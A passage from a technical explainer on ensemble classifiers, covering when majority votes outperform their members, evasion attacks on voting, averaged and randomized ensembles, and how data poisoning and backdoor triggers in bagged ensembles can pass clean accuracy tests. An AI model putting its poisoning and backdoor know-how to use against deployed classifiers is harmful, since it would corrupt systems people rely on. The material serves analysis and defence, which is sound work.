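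In a competent ensemble, the total cost cannot exceed the total saving. The average of a non-negative quantity equals the area under a curve that shows, for each level t, how often the quantity is at least t. In the table, savings are at least 0.2 on 18% of inputs and at least 0.4 on 8%. Savings are multiples of 0.2, so the average saving is 0.2 × 18% + 0.2 × 8% = 5.2%. For costs, the shares are 9% and 5%, so the average is 0.2 × 9% + 0.2 × 5% = 2.8%. The curve for costs in a competent ensemble is never above the curve for savings, so the area under it cannot be larger, and the vote errs no more often than its average member.

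With more than two classes, the vote can be right even when most members are wrong, because the wrong votes may be split among several classes. The proof still treats such inputs as ones where voting reduces accuracy, so it overstates the harm and its conclusion holds.

Competence is sufficient, but not necessary, for the vote to be at least as accurate as the average member. Suppose that exactly one of five members is wrong on 40% of inputs, exactly three are wrong on another 10%, and none are wrong on the rest. The vote is narrowly wrong on 10% of inputs and never narrowly right, so the ensemble is not competent. But the vote's error rate is 10%, while the average member's is 14%. Compared with the average member, the vote's error rate is 20 percentage points lower on the first group of inputs and 40 points higher on the second, but the first group is four times as large.

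Kim and colleagues point out that ties cause a technical problem. When t is 1/2, the left side of the condition covers no inputs and the right side covers exact ties, so a single kind of input that splits the members evenly makes an ensemble incompetent. This is awkward for ensembles with an even number of members. Kim and colleagues address it with a weaker condition, semi-competence, which counts exact ties on the left side instead and applies only to t below 1/2. They prove that semi-competence also rules out harm if no input produces an exact tie between the right class and a wrong one. To avoid such ties, they give one member very slightly more weight than another.

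The extra weight must go to a member, not to a class. The provider that sent all tied messages to the spam folder had a semi-competent pair of filters, but the pair erred twice as often as either filter. If the provider had used the first filter's answer to break ties, the pair would have erred on 10% of messages, the same as each filter. The ensemble must also remain semi-competent after the weights are adjusted. If the first filter erred on 12% of messages and the second on a different 8%, using the first filter's answer to break ties would violate semi-competence and produce an error rate of 12%, above the average of 10%.

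Anyone with enough labelled data to check competence can also compare the error rates of the vote and the average member directly, so the condition is more useful as an explanation than as a test. Theisen and colleagues found that it held in most of their experiments on real data. They also proved that it halves the bound based on pairs, so that a competent vote errs at most twice as often as two random members err together. The condition implies that an attacker who wants the vote to be less accurate than its average member needs to make it narrowly wrong on many inputs without leaving it narrowly right on as many others.

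### Averaged scores have no such bound

Averaging scores can make an ensemble wrong even when almost all its members are right. Suppose there are two classes and 100 members. On some input, 99 members give the right class a probability of 0.505, and the last one gives it 0. The average is 0.99 × 0.505 = 0.49995, just below one half, so the ensemble chooses the wrong class. If this happened on every input, the members' average error rate would be 1%, while the ensemble's would be 100%.

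By squared error the ensemble still narrowly beats its average member, as it must under a convex loss.

A larger ensemble that averages probabilities can do even worse relative to its members. With 1,000 members, 999 could give the right class a probability of 0.5005, and a single member that gives it 0 would still pull the average below 0.5. The ensemble would then err 1,000 times as often as its average member. A majority vote errs at most twice as often as its average member, but no fixed multiple limits the error of averaging in this way. A vote ignores how confident the members are, so the dissenting member would count for only one vote in 100 or 1,000.

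The example depends on the other members being almost undecided. If every correct member gave the right class a probability of at least 90%, the ensemble could be wrong only if at least 44% of its members were wrong, since otherwise the correct members alone would bring the average above one half. By Markov's inequality, the ensemble's error rate would then be at most 2.25 times the average member's. If correct members gave the right class at least 60%, one wrong member in six could be enough, and the limit would be six times. At 100% confidence, averaging is the same as voting, and the limit is again two times.

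Many neural-network ensembles average or sum raw scores, the numbers a network computes before converting them into probabilities. Raw scores have no upper or lower limit, so a single member can outweigh any number of others, however confident they are.

### Attackers who alter inputs

The usual measure of resistance to evasion attacks is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier still gets right after an attacker makes the worst possible change to each one within a set limit. For images, a typical limit allows each pixel to change by about 3% of its full range.

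A majority vote's error rate under attack is still at most twice the average error rate of its members when each is attacked separately. If a change to an image makes the vote wrong, at least half of the members must be wrong on the changed image, so the same change would also work against each of those members alone. The vote can therefore fail only on images where at least half of the members are separately vulnerable. The factor of two then follows from Markov's inequality, applied to the share of vulnerable members instead of W. This argument requires the vote to be deterministic, so that the same image always gets the same answer.

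The vote often does much better than this, because the attacker needs a single change to the input that fools a majority of members at once, while separate attacks can use a different change for each member. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, studied how attacks carry over between models of nearly equal accuracy. Two models' error rates on the altered inputs can differ by at most the share of those inputs on which the models disagree, so a model that nearly always agrees with the attacked one has nearly the same error rate. When Hsu and colleagues attacked the best of a large set of small decision trees, the trees whose predictions differed most from it tended to stay the most accurate. But they also found that an attacker who sees more varied trees can reconstruct more of the training data.

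*Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) compares summing networks' scores with taking a vote when the networks are under attack. The tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and three networks trained in different ways to resist altered images. When attacked separately, the networks had robust accuracies of 46.9%, 54.1% and 54.9%, an average of 52.0%. Summing their raw scores gave 51.9%, no better than the average network.

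The attack on the summed scores also made the ensemble less accurate than its average member on the same inputs. On the images altered to fool the sum, the three networks were right 48.8%, 65.5% and 66.8% of the time, an average of 60.4%, but the sum was right only 51.9% of the time. On most of these images the attack fooled only one network. The least robust network gave its wrong answers such high scores that they often outweighed the scores from the other two.

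A majority vote of the same three networks had a robust accuracy of 57.3%, better than the best network alone. This figure is less certain than an ordinary accuracy, because a stronger attack might lower it. Votes are hard to attack well because most attacks follow small changes in a score, and a vote does not change until a member's prediction does. Attacking the networks' summed scores instead left the vote with 65.2% accuracy. Devvrit and colleagues designed an attack for votes that lowered this to 57.3%. At each step, it targets the still-correct network that is least confident in the right class.

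Some defences use a randomized ensemble, which draws one member at random for each input and uses its answer instead of voting or averaging. On any fixed set of inputs, its expected accuracy equals the average member accuracy, weighted by how often it draws each member. Under attack, its expected accuracy can be higher than the average for members attacked separately, because the attacker doesn't know which member will answer and must choose one change to the input for all of them. It cannot be lower if all the attacks are as strong as possible.

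Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, found randomized ensembles that were easier to fool than a single network. They tested pairs of networks trained by a method that earlier work had credited with large gains in robustness. With one type of network on CIFAR-10, the pair's robust accuracy appeared to be 61.1% under the standard attack, compared with 45.7% for a single network, but it fell to 40.7% under their own attack. Across five types of network and two ways of limiting the attack's changes to the input, the pair was always less accurate than the single network, by about 3 to 7 percentage points.

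The standard attack had missed this because it alters images to increase the members' average loss. With two members, it may make a compromise change that fools neither, even though a change aimed at either one would fool the ensemble whenever the ensemble drew that member. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack goes through the members one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the ensemble's expected accuracy.

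The single network in this comparison was also the pair's first member, drawn about 90% of the time. The pair was therefore less accurate than its best member, but not less accurate than its average member. If the second network failed on every attacked image, the expected robust accuracy would be about 0.9 × 45.7% = 41%, close to what Dbouk and Shanbhag measured. They also found that the best choice was always to use the first network alone.

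Another of their experiments compared a randomized ensemble of three networks with a single network trained separately. The three networks' training was meant to give them different weaknesses. Each was right on about 87% of images altered to fool one of the others, but failed completely on images altered to fool itself. With each network equally likely to be chosen, the ensemble had a robust accuracy of 14.9%. This was better than its members' average of zero when each was attacked separately, but far worse than the single network's 45.7%.

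## Why does the assumption hold so often on clean data?

On clean data, a majority vote is usually more accurate than the average ensemble member because most members are right about most inputs, and inputs that a narrow majority gets wrong are rare. Tests on images, text, and chemical and medical data support this. The gain is large for random forests but often small for neural networks that fit their training data perfectly.

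### What ordinary training supplies

Models trained by the same method, each on a fresh sample of data, will not all classify a given input the same way. In *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) proved for two classes that, as more independently trained models are added, their vote settles on the class that the method's models predict most often. Voting therefore helps on inputs where that class is correct and hurts where it is wrong.

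On clean data the usual answer is mostly right. Nikolaou measured this on an artificial task in which the label depends on a number from 0 to 7, and 16 other yes-or-no inputs are irrelevant. Random flips make 15% of the labels wrong, so even the best possible classifier has an error rate of 15%. A single decision tree, grown on 4,096 examples until it fitted all of them, including the mislabeled ones, had an error rate of 28.0%, while a random forest had 15.4%. The tree's usual answer was almost always the best possible one, so nearly all of its avoidable errors came from chance features of the particular training sample, and voting can remove such errors.

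A real ensemble has only one training set, so its members share many of these accidents. In Nikolaou's task, two trees disagreed on 30.6% of inputs when grown on separate samples, but on only 10.3% when grown on the same sample with different random choices. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, the figures were 29.5% and zero. Resampling the data, restricting the choice of variables and randomizing the starting weights restore some of the missing variety. None of these random choices depends on the inputs the ensemble will later be given, so there is no reason for them to make a bare majority of members fail on the same inputs.

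### How correlation limits the gain

Members' errors are usually correlated, because the same inputs are difficult for all of them. The correlation can be strong. The spam filters, for example, are right about 99% of obvious advertisements and 30% of cleverly written ones. If 13% of messages are cleverly written, the correlation between any two filters' errors is 0.6.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, use a standard formula to show what correlation does to a vote. If N members are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between two members' being right, then the share of members that are right has

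variance = p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

The formula follows from scoring each member 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different members has covariance ρp(1 − p). Adding all the variances and covariances and dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of members that are right. The wrong-vote share W is one minus that share, so it has the same variance.

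If each member is right 70% of the time, the average share of correct votes is 70% for an ensemble of any size. The vote fails when the share falls below 50%, so it usually fails less often when the share has a smaller variance. The table compares independent members with members whose correlation is 0.3. The vote's error rate also depends on how the correlation arises. In the table, the correlated members all give the same answer on a random 30% of inputs and err independently on the rest.

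| Members | Variance, ρ = 0 | Vote's error rate, ρ = 0 | Variance, ρ = 0.3 | Vote's error rate, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.210 | 30% | 0.210 | 30% |
| 5 | 0.042 | 16.3% | 0.092 | 20.4% |
| 21 | 0.010 | 2.6% | 0.070 | 10.8% |
| 101 | 0.002 | below 0.1% | 0.064 | 9.0% |

Without correlation, the variance shrinks towards zero as members are added, but with a correlation of 0.3 it can never fall below p(1 − p)ρ = 0.063, the variance from averaging a little over three independent members. The first 21 members provide most of the gain, and the next 80 reduce the error rate by less than two percentage points.

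The formula shows when extra members stop mattering, but not whether the vote is more accurate than the average member. A very large ensemble could have the same accuracy and almost exactly the same correlation if 5% of its members were wrong on half of the inputs and 55% were wrong on the other half. Its vote would then be wrong on half of the inputs, although its average member would be wrong on only 30%. Real ensembles usually avoid this because their close votes are usually correct.

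### Tests of the competence condition

After ordinary training, most inputs should have a W near zero, and inputs should become rarer as W rises. Inputs on which 45% of members are wrong then outnumber those on which 55% are wrong, and inputs at 40% outnumber those at 60%. Such an ensemble satisfies the competence condition, which requires narrow right majorities to be at least as common as narrow wrong ones. Every member may also be wrong on some inputs, such as test images with a wrong label, but the ensemble still satisfies the condition as long as the vote is right on most inputs.

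Theisen and colleagues checked the condition on test data. For each test example they computed the share of members that were wrong, and from these shares they calculated both sides of the condition at each limit t. Their ensembles covered quite different kinds of model:

| Ensemble | Data |
|---|---|
| Random forests | Handwritten digits, toxicity of chemicals, thyroid disease |
| Bagged random-feature classifiers, which transform the input in a fixed random way and train only a final layer | The same three |
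| Five image networks with different starting weights | CIFAR-10 photographs |
| Bayesian ensembles, whose networks are random draws from a distribution that favours good fits to the data | CIFAR-10 photographs, film reviews |
| 25 copies of the language model BERT, each pre-trained from a different start and then trained further on the task | Seven language tasks from the GLUE benchmark |

The condition held in every plotted case except two of the language tasks. It also held for the five image networks on a newly collected set of photographs and on photographs with artificial corruptions. Those changes affected only the test images, and nobody had chosen them to mislead a particular number of members.

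The exceptions were MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, and SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive. Theisen and colleagues describe the violations as minor and suggest that they may be noise, because these datasets are particularly small. This is plausible, because only close votes can reveal a narrow violation, and a small test set has few of them. If 20 votes are close and each has a 60% chance of going the right way, the wrong ones will still outnumber the right ones about 13% of the time. The condition must also hold for every t, so noise could break it at many points. But the condition held on the smallest of the seven tasks, which has about 250 test examples, so small size alone doesn't show that the violations are noise. An ensemble that violates the condition can still be more accurate than its average member.

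An ensemble can also be competent on a whole test set and incompetent on part of it. Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) studied this with medical images in *OxEnsemble*, using small classifiers built on one shared image network, EfficientNetV2, as members. They adjusted each member to detect at least a chosen fraction of the disease cases in every demographic group, then checked competence on the disease cases alone. On both datasets, no group's ensemble was competent when the required detection rate was below 50%. Above 50%, violations of competence levelled off. Their proof that 50% is the dividing line assumes that members make independent errors, but the experiments agree with it. A vote that helps on most patients can therefore still hurt a group whose disease the members usually miss.

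### Disagreement and improvement

Competence guarantees that voting does no harm but leaves open how much it helps. Theisen and colleagues measure the help with the ensemble improvement rate (EIR), which is the fraction of the average member's error that voting removes:

EIR = (average member's error rate − vote's error rate) / average member's error rate.

They relate this to the disagreement-error ratio (DER), the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree divided by the average member's error rate. The two draws are independent, so the same member can be drawn twice.

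The three spam filters from the first example have an average error rate of 30%, and their vote has an error rate of 20%. Voting removes a third of the error, so the EIR is 0.33. Two random draws of a filter disagree on 31% of messages, so the DER is 1.04.

With two classes, the DER is twice the probability that a second member is right when the first is wrong, so a DER above 1 means the second member is usually right in those cases. Disagreement therefore matters only relative to error. When two filters disagree on 5% of messages, one is usually right where the other is wrong if each has a 4% error rate, but rarely if each has a 30% error rate.

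For a competent ensemble with K classes, Theisen and colleagues proved that

DER ≥ EIR ≥ (2(K − 1)/K) × DER − (3K − 4)/K.

With two classes, the lower bound is DER − 1. With ten classes, it is 1.8 × DER − 2.6, which is positive only if the DER exceeds about 1.44.

The upper bound holds because the vote can correct a member only where it disagrees with that member, and a random member disagrees with the vote no more often than two random members disagree with each other. The lower bound uses the earlier result that a competent vote errs at most twice as often as two random members err together. With two classes, members disagree exactly when one is wrong and the other is right, so the rate at which both are wrong is the average error rate minus half the disagreement rate. The vote's error rate is at most twice this, which rearranges to give the lower bound, DER − 1.

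To test the relationship, Theisen and colleagues varied the size of the members, for example by widening the networks or allowing trees more leaves, and plotted the EIR against the DER. The correlation was at least 0.96 in six of eight settings and about 0.8 in the other two, both on the thyroid data. Some of this correlation may arise because both quantities have the same denominator. The slopes also differed between random forests and random-feature classifiers on the same data, so predicting improvement well from the DER requires knowing the type of model.

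Kim and colleagues predicted the error of a large ensemble from three of its members. They use a ratio they call polarization, which is the share of inputs on which more than half of the members are wrong, divided by the rate at which two random members are wrong together. The earlier bounds limit polarization to 4 in general and to 2 for competent ensembles. For networks that fit their training data perfectly, it was below 4/3 in all cases but one, and they conjecture that this is a general law.

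If the conjecture holds and we ignore ties, the vote is at least as accurate as its average member as long as, on average, no more than three quarters of one member's errors are also made by another randomly chosen member. Networks can therefore share most of their mistakes and still gain a little from voting.

To make the prediction, Kim and colleagues combined the 4/3 with an estimate of how disagreement grows with the number of members. Two draws from an ensemble of N members pick the same member with probability 1/N, so the disagreement rate is roughly (1 − 1/N) times the value it approaches as N grows, or two thirds of that value for three members. The predicted errors were very close to the measured ones for five combinations of network and image dataset. The prediction works because every later member comes from the same process as the first three.

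### Why forests gain more than networks

Theisen and colleagues found that the improvement depends heavily on whether the members interpolate, meaning they make no errors on their own training data. For bagged random-feature classifiers, both the DER and the EIR peaked at about the size where members first interpolated, then fell as the members grew larger. Similarly, every image-network ensemble with a DER below 1 consisted of interpolating networks. The BERT ensembles, whose members are very large models trained on small datasets, had a DER below 1 and a low EIR on all seven language tasks. The Bayesian ensembles, which do not interpolate, had a DER above 1 and a high EIR.

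Random forests were the exception. Their EIR also rose until the trees fitted their resampled data perfectly, but then stayed level. A tree stops growing once each leaf contains examples of a single class, so raising the limit on its size has no further effect, and the trees remain as different from one another as before. Perfect fit alone therefore does not make voting useless. Resampling does not explain the difference either, because the random-feature classifiers were also bagged and still lost most of their advantage.

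A likely explanation is that very large models of the same type converge on the same predictions. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) studies random-feature models that predict a number and have more features than training examples. It proves that an infinite ensemble of these models makes exactly the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. The members' predictions vary around those of the wide model, but they vary less when the members are larger, so averaging them removes less error. A finite ensemble also performs almost the same as one model with the same total number of parameters.

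This result compares an ensemble with a larger single model, which is a harder test than comparing it with its average member. Under squared error, the ensemble in the theorem still beats its average member by the members' spread. The result may also not hold for every kind of network. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained language models repeatedly on a fixed amount of text and extrapolated how far more computing power could lower the loss. Their estimate of the lowest achievable loss was significantly lower for ensembles of independently trained models than for a single model that keeps growing. However, their loss is convex, so averaging is already guaranteed to do at least as well as the average member, and their finding doesn't show how much a vote would gain.

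Recent image models can be too similar for voting to help much, even when their designs differ. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compared six models at classifying brain tumours in about 1,600 MRI scans. Each pair of models agreed on 95.4% to 97.8% of the scans. A majority vote was 95.44% accurate, and the best of several more elaborate combinations reached 95.75%, not significantly better than the best single model. No way of counting votes could have corrected the 52 scans that all six models misclassified, which account for about 70% of the majority vote's errors. The DER was below 1, since even the two most different models disagreed on only 4.6% of scans and the best model was wrong on about 4.4%. Averaging the models' probabilities did, however, give the best-calibrated probabilities of any method.

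Choosing members that work differently can recover some of the gain. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, selected language models by how differently they produce text. Voting together, these models gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than ensembles of equally capable models.

### What an attacker would have to remove

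These results rest on conditions that ordinary training on clean data usually meets without anyone checking them:

1. Most members are right on most inputs, and no important group of inputs is an exception.
2. Where votes are close, narrow wrong majorities are no more common than narrow right ones.
3. The differences between members come from chance, so nobody has chosen how many of them fail on the same input.
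4. Mistakes in the training labels do not push in one direction on particular inputs.
5. The test data resembles the inputs that the ensemble will meet in use.

The fourth condition allows for a lot of ordinary noise. If users mislabel spam and ordinary mail equally often, and less than half the time, an ideal filter trained on their labels still makes the best decision about every message. But suppose they report 30% of ordinary mail as spam and never mislabel real spam. By Nikolaou's formula for one-sided errors, the filter would then treat a message as spam whenever its true probability of being spam exceeds 29%, instead of 50%. Every member would learn the same shifted boundary, so they would vote for the same wrong answers. Test data with the same labelling errors would not reveal the problem.

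One-sided errors of this kind affect all members alike, so the vote is as inaccurate as its members but no worse. To make the vote less accurate than its average member on the target region, an attacker has to break the second condition there. This takes narrow wrong majorities on many inputs at once, which seldom occur by chance, so the attacker needs some control over how many members the poison affects.

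## How can poisoned training data turn the vote against its members?

A majority vote follows most of its members, so if poisoned data makes slightly more than half of them wrong on the inputs the attacker targets, the vote is always wrong there, while a randomly picked member is still right almost half the time. In ordinary bagging, even a single poisoned example is in the training data of about 63% of the members on average.

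### The one-half threshold

Suppose there are two classes, and the poison makes a share q of the members (the poisoned share) wrong on every input in the target region, while the other members are right on all of those inputs. The wrong-vote share W then equals q on every input in the region, so the average member's error rate there is q, and the vote's error rate is either 0 or 100%.

| Poisoned share q | Average member's error rate | Vote's error rate | Effect of voting |
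|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 30 points better |
| 49% | 49% | 0% | 49 points better |
| 51% | 51% | 100% | 49 points worse |
| 63% | 63% | 100% | 37 points worse |
| 95% | 95% | 100% | 5 points worse |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | none |

The vote does worst relative to its average member when q is just above one half. It then errs almost twice as often as the average member, which is close to the maximum for any majority vote. Stronger poison cannot make the vote any worse, but it makes the members worse, so the gap narrows and disappears when q reaches 100% and all members fail alike. An attacker who only wants errors loses nothing by corrupting every member, so the reversal is a side effect of an attack that only partly succeeds.

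When poisoning corrupts fewer than half of the models, the remaining models can outvote them. *SafeNet* (2022) describes an ensemble in which several data owners each contribute one model with one vote. An attacker who controls some of the owners can corrupt their models completely but controls only their votes. In certain cases this ensemble tolerated poison in around 30% of the training data.

On real inputs the threshold can be lower than one half, because clean members make mistakes too. If 20% of the clean members would misclassify a spam message, the vote is tied when q reaches 37.5%. With more than two classes, fewer poisoned members may be enough, since they all choose the same wrong class while the others may split their votes.

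If the poisoned members fail independently, each with a probability above one half, Condorcet's theorem also implies that their majority vote is less accurate than the average member. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the theorem to argue for committees of language models in the opposite case, where each member is more likely to be right than wrong.

### One poisoned example in a bagged ensemble

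Bagging builds each member's resample by drawing N times, with replacement, from a training set of N examples. Each draw misses a given example with probability 1 − 1/N, so all N draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which is about 0.368 when N is large. The example therefore enters a member's resample with probability of about 0.632, however large the training set is.

Now suppose, as an idealization, that one poisoned example is enough to make a member wrong on the target region, and that members without it are right there. With 25 members, the vote is wrong if at least 13 of them drew the example. Adding up the binomial probabilities gives

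P(vote wrong) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.632^k × 0.368^(25 − k) ≈ 0.913,

where k runs from 13 to 25 and C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k members out of 25. The same sum for other sizes gives:

| Members | Average member wrong | Vote wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| 25 | 63.2% | 91.3% |
| 101 | 63.2% | 99.7% |

These are probabilities over the random resamples. Once the provider has trained an ensemble, its poisoned members are fixed, so under the idealization its vote on the target region is either always wrong or always right. Of 1,000 ensembles with 25 members each, about 913 would always be wrong there and 87 always right. With 101 members each, only about three in 1,000 would always be right. Enlarging the ensemble usually helps on clean data, but here it lowers the owner's chance of getting an ensemble that votes correctly on the target region.

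If an attacker cannot choose which members receive the poison, the number poisoned varies by chance, so the largest expected gap comes from aiming for more than a bare majority. With 25 members, the vote's expected accuracy falls furthest below that of its average member when each member has about a 67% chance of being poisoned. With 101 members, this figure is about 60%. A single poisoned example has a 63% chance of appearing in an ordinary resample, which is between the two.

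If the training set contains several such examples, a member is unaffected only if its sample contains none of them. Two examples raise the expected q to 86.5% and three raise it to 95.0%. A large vote is almost certain to be wrong with one, two or three examples, but its disadvantage against the average member shrinks from 37 points with one to 14 with two and 5 with three.

### How realistic is the idealization?

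Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, similarly assume that an attacker fully controls any member whose resample has changed, because they want guarantees that hold for every kind of classifier. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) treats a member flipped by one false label as a worst case, and shows that knowledge of the members can give stronger guarantees than this assumption does. Most models are probably less fragile than the worst case.

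A small change to the assumption can reverse the result. If a member fails only when its resample contains the poisoned example at least twice, q drops from 63.2% to 26.4%, and the vote reduces errors in the target region instead of increasing them.

Real attacks usually need more than one example. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a test on LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights added to an existing model. With ten poisoned examples the backdoor worked 1.7% of the time, and with 25 it worked every time. Accuracy on clean data stayed between about 95% and 97%. Each amount had only one training run, so the exact number of examples at which the success rate jumps is uncertain.

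With a jump this steep, few poisoning levels would split the ensemble between corrupted and working members. Suppose a bagged member fails only if its resample contains at least 15 poisoned examples, counting repeats. Then 10 poisoned examples in the training set would corrupt about 8% of the members, 15 about 53%, 20 about 90% and 25 about 99%. The vote would be far worse than its average member only in a narrow range above 15. An attacker who doesn't know where that range lies would more likely corrupt too few members to change the vote, or nearly all of them.

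Ensembles of neural networks often skip resampling, so every member trains on all of the poison. Then q depends on how often the random starting weights and the order of training lead a member to make the error. In *MetaPoison* (2020), two versions of the poison for a targeted, clean-label attack succeeded in 51% and 60% of cases on average over 100 training runs. If networks failed independently with a probability of 60% on the same target, a vote of 25 networks would be wrong about 85% of the time, compared with 54% if the probability were 51%. But *MetaPoison* did not test a vote, and its averages may combine targets on which the attack nearly always worked with others on which it rarely did.

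### Smaller resamples

The owner can lower q by giving each member less data. If a resample consists of K draws instead of N, it contains a given example with probability

q = 1 − (1 − 1/N)^K ≈ 1 − e^(−K/N),

which is below one half when K is less than about 69% of N. Under the same idealization, a single poisoned example then has these effects:

| Resample size | Average member wrong | Vote of 25 wrong | Vote of 101 wrong |
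|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of N | 63.2% | 91.3% | 99.7% |
| 50% of N | 39.3% | 13.8% | 1.5% |
| 10% of N | 9.5% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |

With half-size resamples, the vote is again safer than its average member, and extra members make it safer still.

Bagging keeps poison out of most members' training data only if the number of poisoned examples, multiplied by the resample size as a fraction of the training set, is below about 0.69. With 10% resamples, six poisoned examples reach 45% of the members and seven reach just over 50%. With full-size resamples, even one poisoned example in a million reaches 63%. The usual explanation for why bagging resists poison is a little too simple because it leaves out resample size. *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) says that most resamples contain no poison when poisoned examples are a minority of the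 training set. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, includes the missing condition that the poison must be small compared with the training set and each voter must use only a subset of the data.

These figures also assume that the attacker doesn't know the random draws. Chen and colleagues note that a voting ensemble can guarantee nothing once the altered examples reach more than half of its members. With half-size resamples and 25 members, about 14% of all training examples each reach more than half of the members by chance. An attacker who knew the draws and could alter any existing example would therefore have many such examples to choose from. Chen and colleagues replace the random draws with a fixed assignment that limits how many members any example can reach, which makes provable defences much stronger.

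The idea of using bagging against poison predates these calculations. In *Bagging classifiers for fighting poisoning attacks in adversarial classification tasks*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2011) treated poisoned examples as a kind of outlier. Earlier work had found that bagging reduces the influence of outliers, especially if the resamples include the most unusual examples less often. Including suspicious examples less often lowers their q without shrinking the resamples. The researchers tested bagging on a widely used spam filter and a detector of attacks on websites, and called the preliminary results very promising.

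Spreading poisoned examples evenly over the members does not always protect the ensemble. Suppose 25 members train on separate parts of the data and one poisoned example is enough to corrupt a member. Thirteen poisoned examples corrupt a majority if each is in a different part, but only one member if they are all in the same part. Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, question the common assumption that an even spread helps. They estimate each example's risk of being poisoned and use this to decide which member trains on it. In their experiments, this method was more robust than existing ensemble methods, provided that the training set was robust enough to begin with.

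### When does overall accuracy reverse?

A vote can be much worse than its average member on the target region and still be better overall, because it keeps its usual advantage everywhere else. Suppose that on ordinary mail the average filter errs 8% of the time and the vote errs 5% of the time. On the target region the average filter errs 63.2% of the time and the vote always errs. If the target region makes up a share β of all mail, then

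average member's error rate = (1 − β) × 8% + β × 63.2%,

vote's error rate = (1 − β) × 5% + β × 100%.

The vote is three points more accurate than its average member on ordinary mail and 36.8 points less accurate on the target region. These differences cancel when β = 3 / (3 + 36.8), or about 7.5%, where both have an error rate of 12.2%. Any mail in the target region makes the vote less accurate than it was before the attack, but the vote becomes less accurate than its average member only when more than 7.5% of mail falls there.

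The calculation assumes that the vote always fails on the target region. For 25 members, averaging over lucky and unlucky resamples instead raises the break-even share to 9.7%.

More poison raises the break-even share further. With two poisoned examples that can each corrupt a member, q is 86.5% and the break-even share is 18%. With three, the break-even share is 38%. The vote makes as many mistakes on the target region as before, but the average member now makes nearly as many, so the region's share must be larger before the vote's disadvantage there outweighs its advantage elsewhere.

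For a targeted attack on one newsletter, 7.5% of all mail is a lot, but it may not be for a backdoor, because the spammer decides how many messages contain the trigger. A spammer who already sends a tenth of the provider's mail could put the trigger phrase in every message.

### Why do clean tests miss the failure?

The break-even share depends on which messages the provider tests. If no test message contains the trigger, the provider still measures error rates of 8% for the average filter and 5% for the vote. These rates are correct, but only for mail without the trigger. A larger test set of the same kind would only make them more precise.

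The vote can have a lower error rate than its average member even on a test set that includes some triggered messages. If they make up 1% of the set, the average member's error rate is 8.6% and the vote's is 6.0%, although the vote misclassifies every triggered message and the average member gets more than a third of them right. To detect this failure, the provider would have to measure errors on the triggered messages separately, which requires knowing the trigger.

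*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) reports this pattern in random forests of 100 trees. Khan and Abusaqer trained the forests on 8,000 small images of either handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and tested them on 2,000 more. In the backdoor experiments, some training images carried a small trigger and a false label. Attack success is the share of test images with the trigger, excluding those that truly belonged to the attacker's class, that the forest assigned to that class.

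| Poisoned training images | Digits, clean accuracy | Digits, attack success | Clothing, clean accuracy | Clothing, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | – | 84.6% | – |
| 5% | 94.8% | 100% | 84.6% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 100% | 83.9% | 100% |
| 20% | 94.3% | 100% | 84.5% | 100% |

The clean accuracies would not alarm an owner. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) reaches the same conclusion for neural networks. More successful backdoors rarely reduced accuracy more than less successful ones did, so checking performance alone does not reveal them.

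The forest's 100% attack success also doesn't show how many of its trees followed the trigger. At the lowest poisoning rate there were 400 poisoned images, so practically every tree trained on hundreds of them. But because each split could use only a few random pixels, some trees may have made little use of the trigger. The vote would always fail whether 60% of the trees followed the trigger on every image or all of them did, but the forest would be far worse than its average tree in the first case and exactly as bad in the second. Khan and Abusaqer did not report the accuracy of individual trees, which would answer the question.

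Poisoning that corrupts only some members leaves one visible sign, which is close votes on triggered messages, such as 63% to 37%. The provider can count close votes on incoming mail without knowing the right answers, and an unusual number of them among messages with the same odd phrase would be suspicious. Once the poison has corrupted every member, the votes on triggered messages are unanimous and this sign disappears.

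### Experiments on poisoned forests

Random forests usually stay accurate when a few training labels are randomly wrong. In Khan and Abusaqer's experiments, giving 20% of the training images a random wrong label lowered the forest's accuracy by 0.75 percentage points on digits and 0.2 on clothing. Logistic regression, a simpler method that fits one weighted sum of the pixels for each class, lost 7.1 and 5.0 points. With ten classes, each image's random wrong label can be any of the nine other classes, so the wrong votes that result rarely form a majority.

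With two classes, all mislabelled examples of a class get the same wrong label, and the damage is greater. In *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022) flipped between 10% and 35% of the labels at random on four two-class datasets. They compared one forest trained on all the data with a vote of several forests trained on separate parts of it. The table shows their accuracy at recognising musk molecules in Musk2 and malware in a set of Android apps.

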